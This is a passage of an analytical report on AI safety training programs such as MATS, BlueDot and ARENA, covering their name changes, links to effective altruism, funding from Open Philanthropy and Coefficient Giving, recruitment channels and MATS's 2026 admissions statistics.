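The program was becoming a separate legal body at about the same time. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) received and managed the program's grants as its fiscal sponsor until 2024. MATS then became an independent charity. Its published documents include a federal tax filing for 2023, so the new organization probably existed by the end of that year. Once Stanford's initiative no longer ran the program, keeping "SERI" in the name would have been misleading, which was a sufficient reason to drop it.

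MATS also added an ampersand to its name in 2023. The April call used "Alignment Theory Scholars", which suggested that everyone worked on theory. By November, when Open Philanthropy awarded the grant recorded in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023), the name was "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", which made theory only one of the subjects. The new name still overstated theory's share of the work. Rocket reported that about a third of the final projects in summer 2023 involved testing models or demonstrating their behavior, and about a fifth involved interpretability.

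MATS still used this name in *Apply to MATS 8.0*, its call for applicants in spring 2025. It has since changed the name but kept the initials. An entry on the Alignment Forum, still titled *SERI MATS*, now gives the name as "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security". The unusual phrase "machine alignment" was probably chosen to fit the old initials.

The new words do describe some of the current research better. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines whether electricity use could help reveal hidden AI computing, and two of its authors thank MATS under its new name. The paper's subject is security and the verification of agreements, which "alignment theory" would describe poorly.

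### Did the programs want distance from effective altruism?

None of the old names in the table includes the words "effective altruism". Organizers made the clearest breaks with that label before FTX collapsed. Stanford's student organizers moved their AI events out of Stanford Effective Altruism in spring 2022, and BlueDot's founders moved their courses out of EA Cambridge that August.

The later name changes don't look like a hurried attempt to escape the FTX scandal. The Stanford program kept its full name for at least seven months after FTX collapsed. The Cambridge fellowship kept "existential risk" in the new name it chose in 2023, which would be a strange choice for people trying to distance themselves from the causes FTX had funded. Open Philanthropy waited three years to change its name.

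Timing alone can't show why a program changed its name, though, because the programs are so young that almost any change would have come after November 2022. An organization that wanted to look less like part of effective altruism would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of a public statement is weak evidence against that motive.

The programs' other behavior is better evidence of their attitude to effective altruism than their names are. MATS still recruits there, which suggests that it did not want to break with the movement. It posted *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* on the EA Forum, and its advice to applicants lists the movement's opportunities board as a place to look for jobs.

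A neutral name is a poor guide to where a program looks for applicants. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) has never mentioned effective altruism or existential risk in its name, but it posted its 2026 call on the EA Forum, and the effective altruism movement's opportunities board listed the round that began in May 2026.

These ties make a real break with effective altruism unlikely. The programs could still want to seem less connected to it, since a neutral public name doesn't stop them from recruiting through the movement. The collapse of FTX can't explain all of their reticence about the connection, because BlueDot's began earlier.

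### New hosts, subjects and audiences

Leaving a host explains the loss of "SERI" well, and also why the Cambridge fellowship needed its own name when it separated from the initiative that started it. It explains CHERI's change to Pivotal less well. After moving to London, the fellowship could hardly keep calling itself Swiss, but it could have become the London Existential Risk Initiative, so the move doesn't explain why the new name leaves out existential risk.

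CHERI may have changed its name to Pivotal partly because its subject narrowed. CHERI offered research on global catastrophic risks in general, whereas Pivotal's main fellowship is now about AI safety, so "existential risk" would suggest a wider choice of topics than fellows have. The same is true of ERA, however, which dropped climate change and nuclear war but kept its name.

MATS is the best example of a program that changed its name as its subject widened. It added security and policy to its research on alignment, and in 2026 it opened tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organizations. The new name still omits several of these subjects. MATS also wants people from more varied backgrounds. In its autumn 2026 call, it sought talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook", including technical researchers with no machine learning experience and policy specialists who know about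 nuclear weapons or US-China relations.

People also didn't understand the old name. In 2021 a reader asked what "alignment theory" meant. Later, someone on the EA Forum spelled out "SERI MATS" for those who had never heard of it, even though many readers there already followed AI safety.

BlueDot may also have changed "AGI" to "AI" to attract a wider audience. A software engineer who thought artificial general intelligence was science fiction might still take a course on AI safety. But BlueDot's main introductory course is now called AGI Strategy, so if BlueDot worried in 2023 that the term would put people off, it had evidently stopped worrying by 2025. Dropping "AGI" from the earlier title is therefore poor evidence that BlueDot wanted to make its subject sound less alarming.

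Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also changed its name with an audience in mind, in its case donors rather than applicants. The change makes older records confusing. MATS lists gifts it received in 2024 under "Coefficient Giving", a name adopted in late 2025, while Good Ventures still uses "Open Philanthropy" in its description of the 2023 grants. Anyone adding up a program's funding has to search for both names and count them as one donor.

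### Whether anything changed besides the name

Very little seems to have changed when SERI MATS became MATS. In summer 2023 the program accepted 69 of its 461 applicants, or 15%, for its first stage. The next winter, under the shorter name, it again accepted 15%. Eight of the 15 mentors in the April call were also in the October one. The organizers kept catastrophic risk as a criterion for choosing mentors and still required a research plan from every scholar.

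MATS moved its initial training, previously online, to Berkeley that winter and introduced research managers. Neither change was obviously connected to the name.

The organizers' descriptions of the program's aim changed only slightly, and no single wording is very significant. In April 2023 the main goal was to help scholars develop "as alignment researchers". This became "AI safety researchers" in October and "AI alignment researchers" by spring 2025.

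On its current mission page, MATS says it wants to train people to address the "technical and strategic challenges posed by increasingly capable AI systems", which could describe the aim of almost any AI research institute. This wording doesn't mention catastrophe, but neither did the short descriptions in the 2023 calls, and MATS is much blunter elsewhere. It tells applicants, "Our only goal is reducing catastrophic AI risks." On its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, MATS tells potential staff that reducing risks from unaligned AI is the world's most urgent problem, and quotes a former fellow who calls the field's task "stupidly ambitious, and infinitely important".

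MATS has kept one phrase through all the changes, and still describes itself as an "educational seminar" program, as it did in 2023. Foreign scholars were then entering the United States on short-term business visas. After an official asked for documents that a different visa requires, one applicant warned others to emphasize the training more than the research at their visa interview. An organization may choose its words partly for immigration officers and charity regulators, who have no interest in its reputation among effective altruists.

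BlueDot's statements changed more. Its launch announcement was about "high-impact careers", whereas BlueDot Impact now says its mission is "to build the workforce that protects humanity". The new wording is further from effective altruist vocabulary but more dramatic about the danger. BlueDot also says that too few people are working to make AI go well, which is the movement's old argument for choosing neglected problems, in words a newcomer can understand without knowing their origin.

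### The case for and against neutral names

Some student organizers thought the old labels deterred good applicants. At Stanford, Mukobi pointed to students who had chosen not to take the effective altruism seminar but came to dinners with AI speakers.

The dinners are suggestive, but they differed from the seminar in more than their label. For example, a dinner takes one evening rather than weeks. A program could get better evidence by advertising the same course under two names to randomly chosen halves of a mailing list, then comparing how many people applied and how well they did.

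Critics of softer names worry that they hide what a program is for, and some people in the field want recruiters to be more explicit about existential risk. This criticism is hard to sustain against MATS, at least regarding that risk. A student might learn little from the program's name or mission page, but the advice to applicants states its aim, and students can read that advice long before they move to Berkeley.

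The critics have a better case about how the programs describe their history. Neither MATS's mission page nor BlueDot's account of its origins mentions effective altruism, so a student who objected to the movement could apply to either program without learning of the connection. The name "SERI MATS" gave more of a clue than "MATS" does, but only to someone who already knew that effective altruists had helped set up Stanford's initiative. A sentence about the founders on each program's history page would inform applicants better than bringing back the old acronym.

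## Who pays for the programs

Coefficient Giving has been the largest donor to most of the nonprofit programs, usually under its old name, Open Philanthropy. It publishes many of its grants, but they can be hard to trace because the money often went to another organization that held or spent it for the program. MATS was not a separate legal entity for its first two years, so none of its early grants list it as the recipient.

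### How to read a grant record

Foundations usually give to registered organizations, so a new program can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the grant and manages the money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) did this for MATS. AI Safety Support received separate grants and paid scholars' stipends, and Conjecture, an AI company, received money to provide office space in London. Finding all these grants requires searching for "MATS" in each grant's purpose as well as in the recipient's name.

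Open Philanthropy says it "recommended" its grants. Most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Both organizations publish grant records, so the same grant can appear on both websites.

The table lists Open Philanthropy's grants for the first four MATS cohorts.

| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | BERI | First cohort | $195,000 |
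| April 2022 | BERI | Second cohort | $1,008,127 |
| October 2022 | Conjecture | London extension, second cohort | $457,380 |
| November 2022 | BERI | Third cohort | $2,047,268 |
| November 2022 | AI Safety Support | Third cohort | $1,538,000 |
| April 2023 | Conjecture | London extension, third cohort | $245,000 |
| June 2023 | BERI | Fourth cohort | $428,942 |
| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | Fourth cohort | $1,240,840 |
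| | | Total | $7,160,557 |

The October 2022 grant is the easiest to miss. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) doesn't specify the cohort, though the date suggests it was the second. Without this grant, the total would be $6,703,177. The payments to AI Safety Support are also easy to miss. Open Philanthropy mentions AI Safety Support's grant on its page about BERI's grant for the fourth cohort, but not on its page about BERI's grant for the third, although AI Safety Support's share for that cohort was over $1.5 million.

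Published amounts can also change. Open Philanthropy updated the figure for the second cohort in January 2023, and the page doesn't give the earlier figure. Someone using an old copy of the records could get a different total.

Open Philanthropy's grants come to about $46,000 for each of the roughly 157 people who completed MATS in those years. Some of that money paid for offices and staff, and other donors may also have contributed.

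### MATS since 2023

Open Philanthropy gave at least another $10.5 million for MATS between November 2023 and December 2024. BERI received $2,641,368 and AI Safety Support received $732,631 for the winter 2023-24 program. For the next two cohorts, AI Safety Support received $2,381,609, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). By then MATS could accept money directly, and Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records $3,382,029 paid to it. Open Philanthropy made two smaller grants late in 2024, giving $709,567 so that up to ten mentors and scholars could continue their research and $660,000 for research expenses.

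MATS's published donor list shows the $3,382,029 as two payments, $3,000,000 in June 2024 and $382,029 in November. The list doesn't include the $3.1 million that went to AI Safety Support for the program, which was 43% of what Open Philanthropy gave for MATS in 2024.

The list could also lead readers to count some money twice. It shows $1.5 million from BERI in 2024, soon after BERI received $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy to spend on MATS. Some or all of the $1.5 million may have come from that $2.6 million.

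MATS clearly passes the funder test. In 2025 it received $20.9 million in cash donations, of which $20.0 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. This was more than all of Open Philanthropy's recorded grants for MATS in the previous four years combined. The next largest donors were BERI, with $450,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with $289,000.

### BlueDot's two totals

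BlueDot Impact says on its current page that it has raised $71 million in total and trained 10,000 people, and it lists San Francisco as its headquarters. An older page, from when it was based in London and had trained 5,000 people, gives the total raised as $35 million.

BlueDot Impact's first $35 million all came from Open Philanthropy. *Senior AI Governance Specialist*, a BlueDot job advertisement from before the last large grant, gave the total as $10 million. A later advertisement gave it as $35 million, "including $25M in July 2025". Good Ventures records that grant as $25,649,888 over three years. BlueDot had four full-time staff at about the time the grant arrived.

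Open Philanthropy had earlier given about $5 million over two years, according to its *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* (2024), and Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* (2023) records a grant of $388,890. The three grants total $31.0 million. An earlier grant, from June 2022, probably accounts for some of the remaining $4 million.

BlueDot doesn't say who gave the other $36 million. Coefficient Giving is the most likely source, given its past support, but the OpenAI Foundation and other donors entered the field in 2026.

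### The offices and other programs

The next table adds up the grants from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving that can be tied to the other main programs. The totals are minimums, since the funder may have listed other grants under a sponsor's name or never published them.

| Program | Period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kairos | Two years from 2026 | $50 million |
| Constellation, including Astra stipends | 2023–2024 | $23.6 million |
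| LISA | Two grants, the later in 2025 | £1.9 million |
| ERA | 2025 | $2.3 million |
| ARENA | 2023–2025 | $1.8 million |
| Pivotal | Under its old name, CHERI | $286,500 |

Constellation's largest award was $16.75 million in June 2024 for programs and running costs, according to Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* (2024). Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* (2023) records $3 million for Constellation's office a year earlier. A third grant, for general support, was $3.2 million.

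Open Philanthropy also funded the stipends that AI Safety Support gave to Astra's first fellows. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship* puts the amount at $617,000. A fellow who saw only the name on the payment could have thought the money came from an independent Australian charity.

ARENA started much smaller, with $18,800 from Open Philanthropy in February 2023. For a later round that year, Conjecture received $223,569 to host the program and AI Safety Support received $146,165. By January 2025, ARENA could get about $1 million in a single grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025* (2025).

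LISA's total includes £1,268,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* (2025). ERA's total is a single award of $2,344,072 in Open Philanthropy's list of grants. Good Ventures also lists $954,911 for ML4Good's bootcamps and $1,686,290 for the PIBBSS summer fellowship, both in spring 2025.

SPAR has grown even faster than ARENA. Its first Berkeley round had no funding, and in August 2024 it received $13,300, according to Longterm Wiki's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research — Research Mentorship Program*. Its parent organization, Kairos, now has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. The money will fund SPAR, student groups, workshops, a residency for people who aren't researchers, and a planned incubator for new organizations. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and planned to have 18 by the end of the year. One reader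 of its announcement warned against hiring too fast, and another thought it was trying too many new things at once.

### Other donors

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding may be shrinking. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest on the EA Forum, estimates that it gave $400 million in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the total from the funders listed. Its giving is forecast to reach $1 billion in 2026, but its share would fall to about 56% because other funders expect to grow faster. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, could go from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. These are rough guesses about AI safety as a whole, and much of the new money may never reach a training program.

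The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve outside evaluators took part in that year's main process, and three of them chose to stay anonymous. The evaluators worked in three groups, including one concerned with fairness and one with freedom.

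The Long-Term Future Fund, which began at the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017, mostly makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Marius Hobbhahn used one of its grants to do safety research alongside his PhD, before he joined MATS and founded Apollo. The fund is now in a transitional period, and its payments may be late. Manifund publishes its grants and can approve them within days. In 2025 it made 234 grants, worth about $6 million in total.

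These donors are less independent of one another than they might appear. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, started with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. BlueDot also gives out grants, partly with money from Open Philanthropy.

The FTX Future Fund once looked like an alternative, but its grants became a liability for recipients when FTX went bankrupt. The people winding up a bankrupt company can try to claw back payments it made beforehand, including gifts that a charity has already spent. Effective Ventures, then the parent of 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022.

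AI companies have given MATS little by comparison, and most of it has been free access to their models. MATS values OpenAI's contribution in 2026 at $120,000, Google's in 2025 at $100,000 and Anthropic's in 2024 at $35,000. The companies spend far more on their own fellowships. Government money has mostly gone to research grants and placements, such as UK AISI's, and has not replaced philanthropic money at the nonprofits.

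AI Safety Camp has run without a major funder on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, while Kairos will have about $24 million a year to spend. The camp shows that a program can survive without Coefficient Giving, but it probably doesn't show that such a program could pay dozens of people to work full-time for three months.

### The funder's case

One team at Coefficient Giving funds most of these programs. It gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its largest recipients include MATS, BlueDot, Constellation, LISA and 80,000 Hours. Asya Bergal, who works on the team, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) that helping people enter the field has been extremely effective and that too few people want to do it.

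Bergal begins by arguing that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has added a whole career's work, which is probably worth more than the few hours of research they gave up to do it. This depends on how good that research would have been and how easily people can change someone's career, and she concentrates on the second condition.

Her main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Her team asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that the team funded. University groups received the most mentions, with 82, followed by 80,000 Hours with 66 and effective altruism conferences with 38.

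The survey provides weaker evidence that the fellowships and courses were influential. Only six people named SERI MATS, five named the online AI safety course that became BlueDot's, and seven named MLAB or Redwood's later bootcamp. The programs were young in 2023, so these low counts aren't evidence that they failed. But most of the influences people named were older, and several were openly part of effective altruism.

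The survey also covered only people who had stayed in the field or seemed likely to enter it, so it left out those who attended the same groups and then chose other careers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey as evidence that field-building helped AI safety grow, but 80,000 Hours was itself the second most common answer and depends on the same funder.

BlueDot's study of its 2022 course is a better test of Bergal's argument, because BlueDot tried to exclude people who would have entered the field anyway. At £440 for each of 342 students, the course cost about £150,000, and BlueDot estimated that 20 people would have been doing something else without it. That is about £7,500 for each additional person. Even if BlueDot's estimate was four times too high, the cost would be £30,000 per person, less than a year's salary for most researchers. The figure for a fellowship such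 as MATS would be much higher, because MATS costs far more per person and many of its fellows were already on their way into the field.

Some readers thought such training might soon come too late. In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one commenter expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028 and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. Another replied that most people's impact in AI safety doesn't come from research, and that newcomers can use the new models too. Kairos once expected the participants it considers most promising, such as the top tenth of those in SPAR, to take one to three years to become useful. It now expects them to take five to nine months.

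A reader of Kairos's announcement raised a more basic worry, that the programs help AI companies move faster. A supporter of Kairos answered that safety is so neglected that the training would be worthwhile even if it produced one researcher making AI more capable for every one working on safety. The reader replied with an example in which progress requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. If companies are short of safety researchers, training one more could let them make use of nine more capabilities researchers. Adding one of each would change the ratio from nine to one to ten to two, but whether this helps depends on whether companies would use the extra safety work to reduce risk or to release stronger models sooner.

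Bergal accepts that field-building can do harm, for example by misrepresenting the ideas or giving influence to people who misuse it, and she mentions Bankman-Fried. She thinks the benefits have been much larger but doesn't set out the calculation.

### The influence of one funder

A program that gets 96% of its donations from one funder has a strong reason to care what that funder thinks. Critics worry that this affects what the programs teach and whom they admit, even if Coefficient Giving never tells them what to do.

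Some evidence suggests that funders influence the programs. Funders' opinions of MATS's mentors, who chose the scholars, affected how many scholars MATS could afford. Kairos thanked Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient Giving grantmaker writes that staff increasingly identify a gap in the field, recruit someone to found a project that fills it, and help the founder get started.

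Open Philanthropy has funded all three organizations in one of Bergal's examples. Adam joined a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team, met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood at one of the team's retreats, did MATS at Redwood, and stayed there to work. Bergal sees this as a success, and it may well be, but a student who should not have been encouraged could have gone just as far without meeting anyone whose budget came from somewhere else.

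Readers of the grantmaker's article argued at length about why so much depends on so few people. One reader, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organizations, including MATS, that could each use another $10 million. That fund's temporary evaluators spend a month or two reviewing grants and then direct millions of dollars, so the reader didn't see why Coefficient Giving had to leave money unspent for lack of staff.

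The grantmaker replied that some organizations deliberately leave some of their funding needs for other donors to meet, because money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer. Others could not use more money well enough to meet its standard, or were waiting to be reviewed. Responding to applications also takes much less time than finding founders. This explains the delays and also confirms that programs see a reason to depend less on Coefficient Giving.

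Another reader said that the people making the decisions also come from a narrow group. The grantmaker had named four colleagues whom Coefficient Giving hired early in their careers, to show that applicants didn't need years of experience. The reader pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford.

A funder's influence over a program's general direction is easier to show than its influence over teaching. Coefficient Giving hasn't publicly told BlueDot what to assign or ARENA whom to accept. The programs' staff often share its views, so they might make the same choices with another donor's money. A program could make the funder's influence easier to judge by publishing its grant conditions and any proposals the funder turned down.

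### Private donors and evaluations

The source of some of the money is not public. MATS lists $44,000 from Vanguard Charitable in 2024 and $50,000 from Schwab Charitable in 2025. Both manage accounts that let people donate anonymously. These sums are too small to affect MATS much, but BlueDot's unexplained $36 million is more than Open Philanthropy's recorded grants for MATS from 2021 to 2024.

Coefficient Giving also makes grants that it doesn't publish. The *AI safety funder bulletin* couldn't determine how much of this money went to AI safety, so its $400 million estimate may be well below the true figure. The Long-Term Future Fund hasn't published a report on its payments in a long time.

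Outsiders know even less about how the funders judge results. Bergal published totals from her survey but couldn't share the individual answers. The grantmaker listed "private information about grantees" as an advantage of working at Coefficient Giving, and said it made staff doubt some projects that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported. A reader suggested telling that fund why Coefficient Giving had passed over each applicant. People choosing a fellowship would also find this information useful, but they can see only that a program received a grant.

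## How applicants since 2023 reached the programs

The programs also publish little about how applicants find them. In May 2023, MATS described its advertising in a reply to people who thought AI safety training was growing too fast.

### Where MATS advertised

At the time, MATS reached applicants mainly through word of mouth, AI safety Slack workspaces, LessWrong, the EA Forum, and the job boards of AGI Safety Fundamentals and 80,000 Hours. Someone with no contacts in the field might have found the 80,000 Hours job board through a search engine but would probably have missed the rest.

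MATS kept its advertising narrow partly on purpose. Critics feared that training programs would draw talented people into AI, where they would make it more capable. MATS answered that it looked for applicants who already wanted to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. It also paid much less than an industry internship.

MATS concluded that its scholars "generally come from AI safety and EA communities", based on a chart of 381 answers to the question "How did you hear about us?" on its interest form for summer 2023. But the form was for people considering applying, and most of the 381 did not join that summer's cohort of 60 scholars. Those who did may have heard of MATS in different ways from those who didn't.

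In the same post, MATS said its median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that 13% of the 60 scholars had a PhD and another 10% were working toward one. So the same cohort could come from both effective altruism and university departments.

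MATS was already starting to recruit more widely for its summer 2023 cohort. It posted on Twitter, and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, mentioned the program on YouTube and TikTok. MATS expected this to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, but it hadn't yet seen a large influx from either source. It also advertised more to AI safety student groups. About 10% of its scholars were postdoctoral researchers, and it wanted more of them. Until then it had relied on the wider AI safety community to reach them, but it admitted that the community probably wasn't doing so.

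By that November MATS was posting to a mailing list for theoretical computer scientists. For summer 2026, it advertised on Corpora, a mailing list for researchers who work with language data. The Cognitive Revolution carried another announcement, addressed to people who build AI. MATS gave each of these audiences its own web link so it could count the visitors from each, but it doesn't seem to have published the counts. It also kept advertising to effective altruists, including in the EA Forum post *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

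### The published referral figures

The best-known referral figures for the main programs come from three rounds in 2023 and 2024.

| Program and round | People covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATS, summer 2023 | 381 people who filled in an interest form | Generally AI safety and EA communities, in MATS's summary |
| BlueDot alignment course, March 2024 | People accepted | 20% from the EA community, 15% from 80,000 Hours, 20% from recommendations BlueDot couldn't trace |
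| BlueDot governance course, August 2024 | People accepted | About 15% from paid advertising |

These figures can't be read as a trend, because MATS asked people before they applied, while BlueDot counted those it had accepted. BlueDot's two courses also covered different subjects and probably attracted different people. Even the latest figures are more than two years old, and the programs have grown a great deal since.

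It is unclear whether Pivotal, ERA, SPAR or LASR Labs has published comparable shares. LASR, a 13-week research program based at LISA, recruits through the movement and posted its call for the round starting in January 2027 on the EA Forum.

In its report on the autumn 2025 round, ARENA lists its recruitment channels as the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety Slack channels and its own mailing list, but it does not give the number of people who came through each. It calls these "relatively narrow channels" and uses almost the same words in its reports on the next two rounds. MATS gave a similar list in 2023.

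Narrow advertising can still reach people with few contacts in the field. Some participants in the winter 2026 round told ARENA that the program was the first place where they didn't feel alone in their interest in AI safety, so they probably hadn't spent years in an active local group. In the following round, ARENA accepted a significant number of doctoral students from outside AI safety.

Coefficient Giving's grantmakers ran a career survey in 2023, which was too early to cover people who joined later.

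### Growth in applications

MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications for five cohorts, along with applicants' education.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| 7.0 (winter 2024-25) | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% |
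| 9.0 (winter 2025-26) | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 35% | 32% | 8% |

MATS's summer rounds attract more applicants than its winter ones, so comparing summers is fairer. Applications rose by 23% between the summers of 2024 and 2025, and by 52% the following year. In September 2025, *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025) put the growth at 70% a year. That is close to the average annual growth since summer 2023, when MATS had 461 applicants, although it may have counted them differently then. Kidd also cited Josh Landes's report that applications to BlueDot were multiplying by 4.7 each year.

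The education figures for summer 2026 can't be right, because they add up to only 75%, while those for every earlier cohort add up to at least 98%. The doctoral share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the missing applicants had doctorates, to 33%, if all of them did. The apparent drop from 28% to 8% is probably an error in the records.

In the table, the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28% over the four earlier cohorts, and the bachelor's share fell. The written summary gives the opposite trend, with more applicants holding only a bachelor's degree and slightly fewer holding doctorates. If the table is correct, MATS was attracting a more academic group of applicants, as ARENA did in 2026. But this doesn't show that those applicants had heard of MATS at a university.

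ARENA's applications doubled, from about 280 for the round it advertised in June 2025 to 571 for the one it advertised in early 2026, but its description of how applicants reached it hardly changed. Growth in applications therefore doesn't show that people are arriving by new routes, because more people may have been looking at the same job board.

### Fellows with an earlier fellowship

Career histories are another way to study how people reached the programs. The alumni dataset by Clay, a mathematics student at Bristol, contains 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal.

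According to *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 80 of the 647 fellows (12.4%) had completed another fellowship first and 72 (11.1%) did one afterward. Since 139 people did at least one other fellowship, 13 must have done one before and another after. MATS tended to come later, with 15.1% of its fellows arriving from another fellowship and 6.9% going on to one. ERA more often came first, with 9.5% arriving from another fellowship and 20.2% going on to one.

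Clay took the low overall figure to mean that fellowships mostly recruit people from outside the usual series of fellowships. That may be true, but those people could still come from the AI safety community, because a fellow who had taken a BlueDot course and led an EA student group would count as having no earlier fellowship.

The 12.4% is probably also too low. Clay thinks the profiles cover a third to half of all alumni, because many people don't list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who do may leave out less competitive programs. The dataset has 218 people from MATS, but one commenter pointed out that MATS claimed 446. Another commenter had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had taken part in an earlier one. Clay gives no breakdown by year, so the figures can't show whether fellows' routes changed after 2023.

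### How MATS chose from 2,203 applicants

The most detailed evidence on any program's applicants is a collection of 31 analyses of MATS admissions, dated May 10, 2026. It has no named author and isn't on MATS's website, but it appears to be internal MATS work. It contains planning notes for the next cohort, its totals of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors match those MATS advertised, and it mentions a step carried out on the "Sanyu-side". MATS's staff page *Sanyu Rajakumar* identifies Rajakumar as the person who runs the application process.

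A note in the collection describes a fault as "saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI tool wrote some of the text. This could explain why several summaries contradict the tables beside them. The tables are probably more reliable, but outsiders can't check them because MATS removed personal details from the data and the collection contains only totals.

In Stage 1, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose research tracks. A language model rejected those who clearly fell below the minimum standard. In Stage 2, the model scored the remaining applications. For the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. In Stage 3, applicants chose mentor streams, and each stream reviewed and ranked its own applicants.

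MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these counts, after the removal of seven duplicate applications:

| Point reached | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed Stage 1 | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached Stage 3 | 804 | 36% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 6% |

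The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. MATS had planned to send about 600 people to Stage 3 based on their scores. The larger number may be due to the three alternative pathways described in MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, which could admit people whose scores were too low.

The Stage 2 score put people from unrelated fields at a disadvantage. MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was in a neighboring field, and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. An applicant who scored 3 for every skill would get a total of 3 with directly relevant experience, but 2.4 with experience in a distant field. The rule doesn't depend on whether someone is an effective altruist, but a physicist who has spent a year on AI safety projects may lose less than an equally good physicist who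 hasn't.

Applicants could choose more than one track, and 76% chose the empirical one. Streams ranked 9% of the people who chose it, compared with 11% for theory and 7% for policy and strategy. An applicant's chances therefore depended partly on their track, which makes it harder to tell how much their contacts mattered.

### What the referees show

Applicants could name up to two referees, and a language model sorted the referees by where they worked. The table uses the counts in MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* and leaves out referees of unknown type. One applicant can appear in two rows.

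| Applicants with a referee from | All 2,203 applicants | 189 ranked applicants | Share of the group that streams ranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI safety organization | 250 (11%) | 49 (26%) | 19.6% |
| Academic AI | 772 (35%) | 87 (46%) | 11.3% |
| The AI industry | 324 (15%) | 33 (17%) | 10.2% |
| Other academic science or engineering | 444 (20%) | 43 (23%) | 9.7% |
| Academic social science, humanities or policy | 223 (10%) | 23 (12%) | 10.3% |
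| Government or a policy organization | 147 (7%) | 18 (10%) | 12.2% |
| Other industry | 296 (13%) | 13 (7%) | 4.4% |

MATS didn't ask for references until Stage 2, so many of the 412 applicants with no categorized referee had probably dropped out or failed before then. Streams ranked only three of the 412. Including them in the comparison makes almost any type of referee look useful, such as an AI safety referee or an academic AI referee.

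Excluding those 412 people, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had an AI safety referee, roughly twice the 8.9% for those who didn't. The difference was small for academic AI referees, at 11.3% with one and 9.7% without.

Mentors could read the references in Stage 3, so a letter from someone they knew may have swayed them. People who have worked for AI safety organizations may also be better prepared for MATS. The totals can't separate these explanations. The written summary recommends making AI safety referees more visible to reviewers, which could increase any advantage from knowing the right people. It also describes government referees as a negative sign, although the table shows that applicants with one did better than average.

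An AI safety referee was not essential, as 140 of the 189 ranked applicants (74%) didn't have one. Between 53 and 102 had neither an AI safety referee nor one from academic AI, depending on how many applicants had both types.

An applicant's choice of referee shows part of their professional network, but not how they heard of MATS or whether they are an effective altruist. For example, Ruth could name her SPAR mentor. She would count as having an AI safety referee if the mentor worked at Apollo Research, but probably an academic one if the mentor worked at Oxford, even though her route to MATS would be the same.

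Tomas, the bank engineer, would probably name two colleagues as referees. MATS would put him in the "other industry" group, which did worst, even if an 80,000 Hours adviser had suggested that he apply. A researcher at a government AI institute could have an AI safety referee without having met an effective altruist.

### Earlier involvement and repeat applications

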